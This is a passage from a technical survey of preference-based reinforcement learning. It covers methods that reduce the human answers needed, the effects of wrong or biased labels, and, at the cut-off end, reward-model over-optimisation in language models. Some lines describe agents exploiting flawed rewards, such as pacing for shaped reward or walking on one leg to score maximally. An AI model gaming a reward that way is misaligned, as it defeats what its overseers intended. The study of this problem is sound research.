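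Part of the narrowing is unavoidable, because an agent already close to the true-reward score has little left to gain. The remaining distance to that score is a fairer measure of slope, and by that measure neither method comes out ahead on both tasks. Between the smallest and largest budgets, Hu and colleagues' method cut the distance by a factor of 3.2 on the walker, compared with 2.0 for PEBBLE. On the four-legged robot, the factors were 1.6 and 2.0, respectively. Scores often varied by 100 points or more between runs, so neither difference is reliable.

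The humanoid was the only task where better questions gave little early advantage. With 5,000 answers, too few for better questions to help much, both methods failed almost completely. The lead grew slightly at 10,000.

These figures also overstate the effect of selection, because the full method combined asking about recent behaviour with two other changes: it trained the policy more often on recent experience and cut each answered pair into many shorter training pairs. The table does not compare the method with uniform sampling, because PEBBLE used disagreement sampling here.

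Merker and colleagues likewise found the greatest advantage within the first ten questions. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that selection rules give a head start, at least for small budgets, but no good evidence that any of them makes the curve steeper in deep reinforcement learning.

A selection rule based on information gain can also help decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected gain, and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. They proved that this is the right time to stop, because later questions can't be expected to add more than the best one available now. In simulation, the rule stopped close to the ideal point on all four tasks. However, the penalty has to be in the same units as the gain, so somebody must first decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a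 person's time.

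## Training methods that need fewer human answers

A better training method can also reduce the number of human answers needed, even if the questions stay the same. Some methods prepare the agent or the reward model before anyone answers, and others extend the answers to behaviour that nobody has judged.

### Exploring before the first question

PEBBLE, the baseline in many of the experiments described so far, was originally designed to need fewer human answers. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) made two main changes to Christiano and colleagues' training loop.

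An untrained agent mostly twitches, and comparing one twitch with another teaches the reward model little. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this phase, the agent's reward for reaching a state $s$ is

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th closest of all the states stored so far. States unlike anything in the store earn the most, so the agent spreads out and the first clips show people a wide range of behaviour.

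PEBBLE also reuses old experience, whereas Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from each batch and then discard it. PEBBLE's off-policy algorithm stores experience and learns from it many times. The stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each change.

On three walking and running tasks with a synthetic teacher, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched an agent trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. The team's version of the older method, even with 2,100 answers, did worse than an agent trained with that method's algorithm on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance considerably, and exploration improved it further. The robot-arm tasks had budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 answers.

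The number of answers PEBBLE saves is hard to measure because its reinforcement learning algorithm also learns faster from any reward. Metcalf and colleagues later scored PEBBLE and the older method as a share of what an agent achieves with the true reward. On the walker, the older method scored higher, with 0.51 against PEBBLE's 0.21 at 50 answers and 1.0 against 0.85 at 1,000. On button pressing with 20,000 answers, PEBBLE scored 0.72 and the older method 0.18. If each method was compared with an agent using the same algorithm, as the formula implies, the older method had an easier target on the walker. Even so, the walker scores suggest that part of PEBBLE's advantage comes from faster learning rather than a smaller need for feedback.

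The researchers who ran the PEBBLE study were the only people who answered questions in it. They used 200 answers to teach the walker to use both legs. An agent trained on the programmed reward had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

### Training the reward model on its own predictions

The agent's store contains far more pairs of segments than people will ever compare. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, used some of these pairs for training by letting the reward model label them. They added two techniques to PEBBLE:

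- **Pseudo-labels.** The reward model predicts the answer for random unlabelled pairs. If its confidence exceeds a threshold of 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task, the software treats the prediction as if a person had given it.
- **Cropping.** The software trims 60-step segments to a random length between 45 and 55 steps. Both segments in a pair get the same length but can start at different points, and the answer stays the same.

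Under the Bradley-Terry model, the summed rewards of two clips must differ by at least 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%, so only pairs with a large predicted difference receive pseudo-labels. Training on such a pair unchanged would have almost no effect, because the model already predicts the label. Cropping makes the label more useful, because the model may predict it less confidently for the cropped clips. It also turns each human answer into as many as 1,441 slightly different training pairs, on the assumption that a person would give the same answer for all of them.

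Park and colleagues report that SURF needed 400 answers to match training on the true reward in a task where a robot arm opens a window, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. This sixfold saving is doubtful. The 2,500 comes from the original PEBBLE experiments, where it was the smallest number of answers listed for that task, so fewer might have been enough. Those experiments also used segments of only 10 steps, so the 2,500 comparisons showed 50,000 steps of behaviour, about as much as the 48,000 steps in SURF's 400 comparisons of 60-step segments.

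The comparison at equal budgets is better evidence, though a synthetic teacher gave all the answers. With the same few hundred answers, SURF succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts and PEBBLE in about 50%. On the walker, with budgets from 50 to 400 answers, both techniques helped, and SURF's lead was largest at 50 and 100.

### Learning how the environment behaves

Every step the agent takes shows what an action leads to, whether or not anyone judges it. Metcalf and colleagues use this information to train the reward model. A network turns the current state and action into a short list of numbers, and a simple layer uses them to predict a similar description of the next state. The reward is a weighted sum of the same numbers. The network learns which actions have similar consequences before people answer, so an answer about one action also informs the reward for similar ones.

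The network can be trained to predict the next state in two ways. The simpler method moves the predicted description closer to the real one. The contrastive method requires the prediction to fit the real next state better than it fits other states. In tests, the simpler method often failed on robot-arm tasks, because successive states look so alike that the network could satisfy the objective by giving every state the same description.

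The table compares PEBBLE, SURF and the contrastive version, using Metcalf and colleagues' runs with an error-free synthetic teacher. It omits the four-legged robot because their published figures for it conflict. As before, a score of 1 means that a method performed as well as training on the true reward, averaged over the whole run.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | Next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
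| Two-legged walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Next-state prediction's lead over PEBBLE shrank between 50 and 500 answers on the walker and cheetah tasks, and had disappeared by 10,000 answers on the button-pressing task. With 20,000 answers, plain PEBBLE was slightly ahead on both robot-arm tasks.

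The study describes a tenfold reduction in human answers, from 500 to 50, but its scores support a smaller figure on two of the three walking and running tasks. With 50 answers, the study's method scored 0.62 on the walker and 0.70 on the cheetah. PEBBLE needed between 250 and 500 answers to match the walker score and just under 200 to match the cheetah score. The study's method therefore reduced the number of answers by a factor of five to ten on the walker and about four on the cheetah.

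On the robot arm, much of the gain may come from the modified reward network that the method needs, rather than from predicting the next state. This network processes states and actions separately before combining them. With 2,500 answers, the network alone scored 0.58 on the button task and 0.33 on sweeping, better than the full method on both. On the walker, the network alone scored slightly below PEBBLE, so the gain there must come from the prediction.

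SURF's results were less stable. On the cheetah with 500 answers, it did much worse than PEBBLE. Bai and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks, most of them with 100 or 200 answers, and SURF averaged 43% of the true-reward score while PEBBLE averaged 53%. They gave every method the same network, learning rate and batch size, which may not have suited SURF. The reward model may also have been confidently wrong about too many pairs because it was trained on so few answers.

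Uneven tuning also makes the size of these savings uncertain. Metcalf and colleagues kept the competing methods at their published settings but tuned the learning rate and other settings of their own method separately for different tasks. The competing methods might have needed fewer answers if they had been tuned as carefully.

### Starting from bad behaviour

Demonstrations give an agent good behaviour to imitate, but somebody has to produce them. Bad behaviour costs almost nothing. SDP, the method in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, uses it in three steps:

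1. The software collects 50,000 steps from an agent that acts at random and labels each with the lowest reward possible in the task.
2. The reward model trains on these labels, so it starts out scoring aimless behaviour low.
3. The agent learns from the same data and then acts for a while, so that the first questions show people something new.

The labels are slightly wrong because even a random agent sometimes does something useful. The resulting bias was small in the study's tests, but it would presumably be larger if the supposedly bad data contained a lot of competent behaviour.

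The researchers tested PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods with and without SDP on nine simulated tasks, using the same number of answers each time. Adding SDP improved performance by a statistically significant amount in 23 of the 36 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. A comparison counted as an improvement if either final performance or performance over the whole run improved significantly, but chance alone would explain no more than about two of the 23. Because the number of answers was always equal, the tests didn't measure how many answers SDP can replace.

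SDP also has the strongest evidence from human participants of the methods in this section. Sixteen people, most of them with a background in AI, trained agents to control a simulated pendulum with 40 answers or a pole on a cart with 48. Agents with SDP did significantly better than agents with PEBBLE on both tasks, either in final performance or over the whole run. Participants used both methods, and a session for one task lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Even if a session covered both methods, that is at least 37 seconds per answer, far more than the three to five seconds it takes to judge a clip. Some of that time presumably went to instructions and waiting for the agent to train. When the number of answers is already small, a method that trains faster might therefore save people more time than one that needs fewer answers.

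A survey of 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the studies' own authors.

### Reusing earlier tasks

SDP worked about as well when its bad data came from another task with the same robot, such as standing instead of walking. Few-shot preference learning, a method by Hejna and Sadigh, reuses human comparisons from many earlier tasks. It first trains the reward model on them with meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that need only a few updates to fit a new task. Hejna and Sadigh reported that new robot-arm tasks then needed about a twentieth of the usual number of human answers.

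That saving doesn't count the comparisons collected on earlier tasks. Suppose a team collects 5,000 answers on each of ten tasks, and each new task then needs only 250. The team saves 4,750 answers per new task, so it takes 11 new tasks to recover the initial 50,000. If the earlier answers already exist, or a program can supply them because those tasks have known rewards, the saving starts with the first new task. In both cases, the new task has to resemble the earlier ones.

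### AI answers, with people for the hard cases

An AI model can also answer the easy questions and leave the rest to people. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a system called ROVED that works this way. The easy questions go to an embedding model, a network that turns images and text into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a matching description. The rest go to a more accurate "oracle", which can be a person or a large AI model.

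For each pair of segments, ROVED does the following:

1. The embedding model scores every image by its similarity to a description of the task, such as "open the door". The segment with the higher total gets the label "better".
2. The reward model predicts the chance $p$ that this label is right, and the software computes the mismatch, $-\ln p$.
3. If the mismatch is below a lower threshold, the software keeps the label.
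4. If the mismatch is above 6.9, the software reverses the label. This happens when the reward model gives the label less than one chance in 1,000 of being right.
5. Pairs between the two thresholds count as uncertain. The software sends some of them to the oracle, up to a quarter of each batch of 128 pairs.

The lower threshold moves during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta s$$

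Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels kept at the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the mismatches, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, the threshold falls from 1.54 to 1.14. The software therefore accepts a label if the reward model assigns it a probability of at least 21% at the start, and at least 32% at the end. This means it relies more on the embedding model while the reward model is still poor.

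The oracle's answers train both the reward model and a few layers added to the embedding model. The added layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next, much as Metcalf and colleagues' network learns to predict the next state.

On eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched or beat PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers. The reduction was about half on most tasks, 64% on pressing a button, 67% on sweeping and 80% on opening a drawer. After training on a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer answers. In the best case, it needed 2,500 instead of 25,000, not counting those used for the earlier task.

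Ghosh and colleagues set the budgets by finding the smallest number of answers with which PEBBLE succeeded in more than half its attempts. The savings therefore apply where feedback is scarce, and they may shrink once PEBBLE has as many answers as it can use. They do not identify the oracle in their main experiments, but it was almost certainly a synthetic teacher, because each run used thousands of answers and each setting had five runs. They report no trial with people, who would probably find the selected pairs harder to judge than average because the filter picks out uncertain ones.

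In a separate test, the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2024. ROVED matched a system that relied entirely on Gemini, but sent it 10,000 questions instead of 20,000. At about five seconds per question, this cuts the answering time from 28 hours to 14 if the questions run one after another. The embedding model takes less than a hundredth of a second per question. Newer vision-language models can answer every question, as in the ranking experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, so whether it is worth filtering questions with an embedding model first depends on the newer models' price and speed.

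### Errors that more cheap labels repeat

Cheap labels can be wrong in two ways. Random errors partly cancel as labels accumulate. A consistent error, such as always preferring a gripper that is close to the drawer handle even when it isn't pulling, stays however many labels there are. If $b$ is the size of the consistent error and $c$ measures the random part, the error in the learned reward after $n$ labels is roughly

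$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{c}{n}}$$

If $b = 0.1$ and $c = 4$, for example, the error is 0.22 with 100 cheap labels, 0.14 with 400 and 0.102 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.1. Human answers with the same randomness but no consistent error would reach an error of 0.1 after 400 answers. With more than 400, their error would be lower than any number of cheap labels could achieve alone.

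Ghosh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Agents trained only on the embedding model's scores, which are unlimited, never achieved meaningful success. When the oracle's answers trained the reward model but not the embedding model, the success rate rose at first and then fell, because the embedding model's labels became more misleading as the agent's behaviour changed. The success rate also rose and then fell when the embedding model learned from the oracle but not from the agent's actions.

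Pseudo-labels are more limited because they contain no new evidence about what a person wants. They can extend existing answers to similar behaviour, which helps when answers are few. But if the reward model wrongly predicts with 99% confidence that a person would prefer standing still to crawling, SURF will label more pairs that way and make the mistake harder to correct. Park and colleagues found that performance dropped when they lowered the confidence threshold to 95%, and dropped slightly when they used many more pseudo-labels per human answer. ROVED's reversed labels carry the same risk, since they replace the embedding model's label with the reward model's prediction.

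Like disagreement sampling, ROVED's filter misses errors that the models share. The reward model learns largely from the embedding model's labels, so it can pick up the same bias. Sending people a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree would expose such errors, though some of the answers would turn out to be unnecessary. This waste may be modest. When Ghosh and colleagues sent the oracle randomly chosen pairs instead of uncertain ones, ROVED did worse than with the filter but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of answers.

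## Wrong and inconsistent answers

People make mistakes too. Some are consistent, like the errors in cheap labels, and remain however many answers a team collects. Others partly cancel out, so a team can make up for them by buying more answers.

### Kinds of error

The simplest error is a random slip, such as pressing the wrong arrow key, which reverses the answer even if one segment was obviously better. Errors of judgment happen mostly when the two segments are about equally good. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for these, but not for slips.

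Other errors follow a pattern. A short-sighted judge remembers the end of a clip but forgets the beginning. People may also judge by what is easy to see. In the FARPLS study, two thirds of the people using the plain interface overlooked how hard the robot pressed on things.

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 60% of them prefer a fast robot and 40% a careful one, fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of speed, and an agent that maximises this reward is always fast. Collecting more answers from the same people gives a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the other 40% remain just as dissatisfied with the agent.

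### Teachers with one fault each

The B-Pref benchmark gives each of its imperfect synthetic teachers a single fault, so that any change in performance has one cause. Lee and colleagues used these settings:

- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- The noisy teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model. It errs 38% of the time on segments half a point apart, but less than 1% of the time when the gap is five points.
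- The short-sighted teacher shrinks each step's reward by a tenth for every step that comes after it. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The tying teacher calls two segments equal if they differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average segment.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if neither segment reaches that same threshold.

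None of them has a bias towards visible features, and none imitates a group of people who disagree.

Wrong answers, from the mistaken and noisy teachers, often led to poor performance. Ties and skipped questions did not, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than a perfect teacher's answers. Metcalf and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with all six teachers and published the scores, where 1 again means performance equal to training on the true reward:

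| Task and answers | Perfect | Mistaken | Noisy | Short-sighted | Tying | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Four-legged robot, 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Press a button, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sweep into a hole, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Reversing one answer in ten lowered the score by 18% to 41%. The other faults lowered it much less, except for noise on the four-legged robot. On the sweeping task, each of four faulty teachers gave higher scores than the perfect one, but scores there typically varied by 0.1 to 0.25 between runs.

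Allowing ties probably helps because a perfect teacher's choices don't show how much better one segment is than the other. When the teacher has to choose between two nearly equal segments, the reward model may learn a large difference that isn't there.

### The price of random flips

Suppose a person would prefer segment A with probability $p$, but a share $e$ of all answers comes out reversed. The software then sees A win with probability

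$$p' = e + (1-2e)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

At a flip rate of 10%, a 60% preference looks like a 58% preference. The evidence that A is better has shrunk to 0.8 of its former size, while the random scatter in the answers is about the same as before. Under the square-root law, the number of answers has to grow by $1/0.8^2$ to restore the precision, and in general by

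$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Flip rate | Answers needed | What 1,000 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times as many | 810 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 640 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 360 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 160 |
| 40% | 25 times | 40 |

At a flip rate of 50%, the answers contain no information. The number of answers needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%, so cutting the rate from 30% to 20% saves far more answers than cutting it from 10% to zero.

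The calculation assumes that flips are independent and equally likely on every pair, that the software knows the flip rate and allows for it, and that the segments in each pair are close. For segments two points apart, a 10% flip rate multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 2.3 instead of 1.6. The formula also assumes that the person's answers are noisy even without flips. Flips remove more information from a perfect teacher's answers. A perfect teacher's answer to an evenly balanced question carries one bit, and a 10% flip rate reduces that to 0.53 bits, which suggests a factor of 1.9.

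Metcalf and colleagues' scores allow a rough check. On the walker, 500 answers with 10% reversed did about as well as an estimated 270 perfect ones, based on the scores at neighbouring budgets, so the errors raised the number of answers needed by a factor of about 1.8. The factor was about two on the button task, where 10,000 answers with some errors scored 0.47 and 5,000 perfect ones scored 0.48. It was at least four on the four-legged robot, where 2,000 answers with some errors did no better than 500 perfect ones.

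The formula is therefore better read as a lower estimate of how much extra feedback wrong answers require. It covers only the precision of the reward model. In practice, a neural network can also memorise wrong answers, and an agent misled early in training can get stuck in poor behaviour. The harm also depends on how the software uses the answers, since flips affected LiRE's ranked lists less than separate comparisons.

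### Errors that more answers confirm

Suppose clip A looks one point of reward better than clip B, but in A the robot presses so hard that it loses three points of true reward. B is then really two points better. People who can't see the pressure prefer A 73% of the time, although people who could see it would prefer B 88% of the time. With 100 answers, the share preferring A might be anywhere from 64% to 82%. With 100,000, it is almost exactly 73%, and the reward model ranks A above B with even less statistical uncertainty. To correct the error, researchers have to change the question, for example by showing contact force on the screen, or ask people who judge differently.

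Answers may also look wrong because researchers have made a wrong assumption about how people judge. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the possibility that people judge a segment by regret, roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than by the sum of its rewards. Someone who judges by regret can be consistent and still appear to make mistakes when a researcher checks their answers against summed rewards.

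A reward model can learn the wrong reward even when every answer is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues) studies reward models that rely on spurious correlations. If the better clip in every pair also shows the robot's arm raised, the reward model may learn to reward a raised arm. Here too, another thousand pairs of the same kind won't help, but a few pairs in which the worse clip shows the raised arm might.

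### People against programs

In the 2017 robotics experiments, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Atari, human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers, so each synthetic answer was worth about 1.7 human ones. If random flips were the only cause, these ratios would imply flip rates of about 15% in the worst robotics case and 11% on Atari, similar to the 10% to 20% disagreement in *MENTOR*. But flips were probably not the only cause, since Christiano and colleagues also suspected inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run.

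A year later, Ibarz and colleagues studied the effects of noisy human labels in Atari games. Labeling mistakes should be especially harmful in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where nearly every pair is a tie. In the earlier example, only about 14 of 6,800 answers contained information about what earns points. An annotator who wrongly picked a winner in 1% of the ties would add about 68 false preferences to those 14 true ones.

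Some of the trouble came from annotators trying to help. They had no experience of reinforcement learning, and they seem to have favoured promising exploration, which left agents stuck in fruitless moves. This kind of help, called reward shaping, rewards progress before the agent reaches the goal. It had worked in Enduro, where passing cars is both the progress and the goal. But if people reward steps towards a ladder and don't penalise steps away from it, the agent can earn more by pacing back and forth than by climbing.

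Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison of human and synthetic labels in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, with 1,000 labelled pairs for each task. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgments, more than 90 for each label used to train the reward models. A second set of agents learned from pairs labelled by a perfect synthetic teacher.

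| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and program agreed, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after the first round, crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after the first round, program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score after the last round, crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Score after the last round, program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first round, the crowd and the program labelled the same pairs. They agreed least often on running, where their agents performed almost equally well, and most often on walking, where the crowd's agent was ahead by the largest margin. On these three tasks at least, agreement with the true reward is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of answers will be. Part of the reason is that the crowd often called ties and the program never did. Calling a tie between two clips of aimless twitching counts as a disagreement with the program, but it may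 be the better answer.

The crowd's agents and the program's performed about equally until the last round of questions, 190,000 steps into a run of 500,000. For the rest of the run, the crowd's agents were behind on all three tasks. The crowd's standing agent stayed near 0.6, while the program's averaged 0.96. Random mistakes can't explain this, because a majority of 50 people who each made mistakes a fifth of the time would almost never be wrong. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal. The crowd may also have had a different idea of the task, since the agent that learned walking from people was running, with both feet off the ground at times.

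People in the crowd agreed with each other least at the start, when their answers were most useful compared with the program's. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Keeping only the pairs on which people agree most can make results worse. After the first round, the team compared training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs and the 100 pairs with the least agreement. For walking, the scores were 0.56, 0.87 and 0.49, respectively. Random pairs also scored highest for standing, and for running they scored only slightly below the high-agreement pairs. A plausible reason is that people agree most on obvious pairs, so training only on those gives the reward model no examples of finer distinctions.

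### Assuming errors and removing them

The oldest remedy is to assume that every answer has the same fixed chance of being random, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Lee and colleagues tried a similar method, label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards 95% certainty instead of 100%. It helped only marginally on the walker task with 500 answers, 10% of them reversed.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer is more likely to be wrong if a partly trained reward model gives it a very low probability, and therefore a high loss. Suppose the model gave every trusted answer a probability of at least 61%, which is a loss of no more than 0.5. If one of those answers had been reversed, its probability would have been at most 39% and its loss at least 0.93.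 RIME bases its threshold on this reasoning and adds a margin because answers about new behaviour can also have a high loss. ROVED later used the same threshold and the same rule for reversing the labels with the highest loss. RIME ignores all the answers that are neither trusted nor reversed, whereas ROVED sends some of them to an oracle.

RIME also trains the reward model before the first question, because a poor reward model would throw out good answers. While the agent explores, the reward model learns to predict the exploration reward. This keeps the agent from losing what it learned during exploration when the first noisy answers arrive.

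This table gives results with 30% of the answers reversed. The first two columns are returns and the last two are success rates:

| Method | Walker, 1,000 answers | Four-legged robot, 4,000 | Press a button, 20,000 | Hammer a nail, 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE without the worst-fitting answers | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
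| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Removing suspect answers clearly helps when answers are flipped at random, but smoothing does not. The simpler method in the third row came close to RIME on two tasks, but it had the advantage of being able to drop up to 30% of the answers when exactly 30% were wrong. Nobody knows the error rate for a real group of annotators. RIME didn't help on every task. Averaged over five error rates, it was level with PEBBLE on the running cheetah.

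RIME reduces the harm from flipped answers but doesn't eliminate it. With 500 answers on the walker, its return fell from 909 at a flip rate of 10% to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the answers to 1,000 raised the return at 30% to 741. On the walker, the four-legged robot and the button, doubling the answers recovered between half and two thirds of the performance lost when the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. By the flip-rate formula, a full recovery would take four times the original number of answers.

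Methods that reduce the number of answers needed can make errors worse. SURF's pseudo-labels can repeat a teacher's mistakes, and it averaged 211 on the walker over the same five error rates, while PEBBLE averaged 692. Learning how the environment behaves is safer, because that information doesn't come from people. With 500 answers, 10% of them reversed, Metcalf and colleagues' next-state prediction scored 0.81 on the walker, above the 0.74 that PEBBLE reached with perfect answers.

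Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students from unrelated fields, who gave 100 answers to teach a hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly beat PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random errors, the 100 answers would have carried about as much information as four correct ones, which seems too few to teach a backflip. The students probably erred mostly on pairs that were close in quality, or had a different but workable idea of a good backflip.

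### Cautious cuts

Another approach treats every answer as correct. It starts with all candidate rewards and, after each answer, removes the ones that disagree with it. This is efficient if the answers are perfect, but a single wrong answer permanently removes the true reward.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, cut candidate rewards more cautiously by collecting answers in batches and assuming that at most a certain share of each batch is wrong. With batches of ten and a limit of 20%, they keep a candidate if it agrees with at least eight answers in the batch. The true reward is never cut as long as no batch contains more than two errors.

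A candidate that guesses every answer at random has 1 chance in 1,024 of matching all ten, but 56 chances in 1,024 of matching at least eight. At that rate, if two mismatches in ten are allowed, it takes about 2.4 times as many answers to eliminate the same share of such candidates.

The limit also has to be well above the average error rate. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of all batches of ten will contain three or more errors, and the first such batch can rule out the true reward. A shared bias is worse because it can make most of the answers in a batch wrong at once.

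Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and on a robot hand that turns objects, among other tasks. It matched or beat existing methods when all answers were correct, and did significantly better when many were false. The agents in these tests planned their actions with a model of the environment instead of training a policy, so the results may not apply to the usual training loop.

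### Errors that depend on the behaviour

RIME's main tests reversed answers at random, but people's mistakes depend on what they are looking at. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with errors that depended on features of the behaviour. In some tests the teacher erred on segments that resembled each other, and in others on pairs that differed greatly in the force at the robot's joints. In a third kind, called margin noise, the teacher erred on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain. They also combined these patterns, and built a hostile teacher whose errors were designed to evade RIME's filter.

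These are some of RIME's average returns over five runs:

| Task | Which answers are wrong | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | Similar segments | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| | Uncertain pairs | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| | Similar segments | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
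| | Uncertain pairs | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

On the cheetah task, errors about uncertain pairs did far more damage than random errors, and at a 40% error rate the agent learned nothing. On the walker task, they were mostly no worse than random errors. Across three tasks and eight patterns of error, RIME earned a lower return with patterned errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 cases at a 10% error rate, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so RIME's protection against patterned errors is unreliable but does not always fail.

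The filter can't detect a wrong answer when the reward model predicts 50%, because right and wrong answers are then equally surprising. Some of these pairs are nearly equal in true reward, so an error on them does little harm. Others are far apart in true reward, but the model hasn't learned to tell them apart yet. Disagreement sampling is meant to select this second kind, so a teacher who gets them wrong spoils the most valuable answers.

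Methods with no filter often did as well as RIME or better. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the settings on the cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. SURF was often the worst of the four methods, and RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where the reward models disagree, tended to be the most stable.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 46% of its answers wrong. By the flip-rate formula, an agent would need about 140 times as many answers as it would with no errors. Yet the agent learned fairly well, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the model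 was wrong just as often, and again mainly on similar images, but the agent never learned to score.

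## How gains grow with preference data in language models

Teams that train chatbots collect comparisons of text instead of video clips. A person reads a prompt and picks the better of two responses. The reward model gives each whole response a single score.

The policy starts as a language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text. It can write a reasonable response to most prompts, so it starts far ahead of an untrained robot, and training mainly has to make its better responses more common. There is also no agreed maximum score for a piece of writing. Researchers therefore report how much the policy improves on the starting model, measured either by reward or by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the policy's response is preferred to the starting model's.

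### A limit on how far the policy may move

The reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the ones people compared. Developers therefore limit how far the policy may move from the starting model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained policy gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence for that prompt is

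$$K = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two models behave identically. If the starting model gives a particular response one time in a hundred and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes $N$ responses, and the software keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The conventional figure for the resulting KL divergence from the model's ordinary output is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and usually needs far more divergence to reach the same reward.

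### Over-optimisation and the amount of data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as the divergence grows. Human answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a synthetic teacher and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

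With $d = \sqrt{K}$, two formulas described the gain in true reward:

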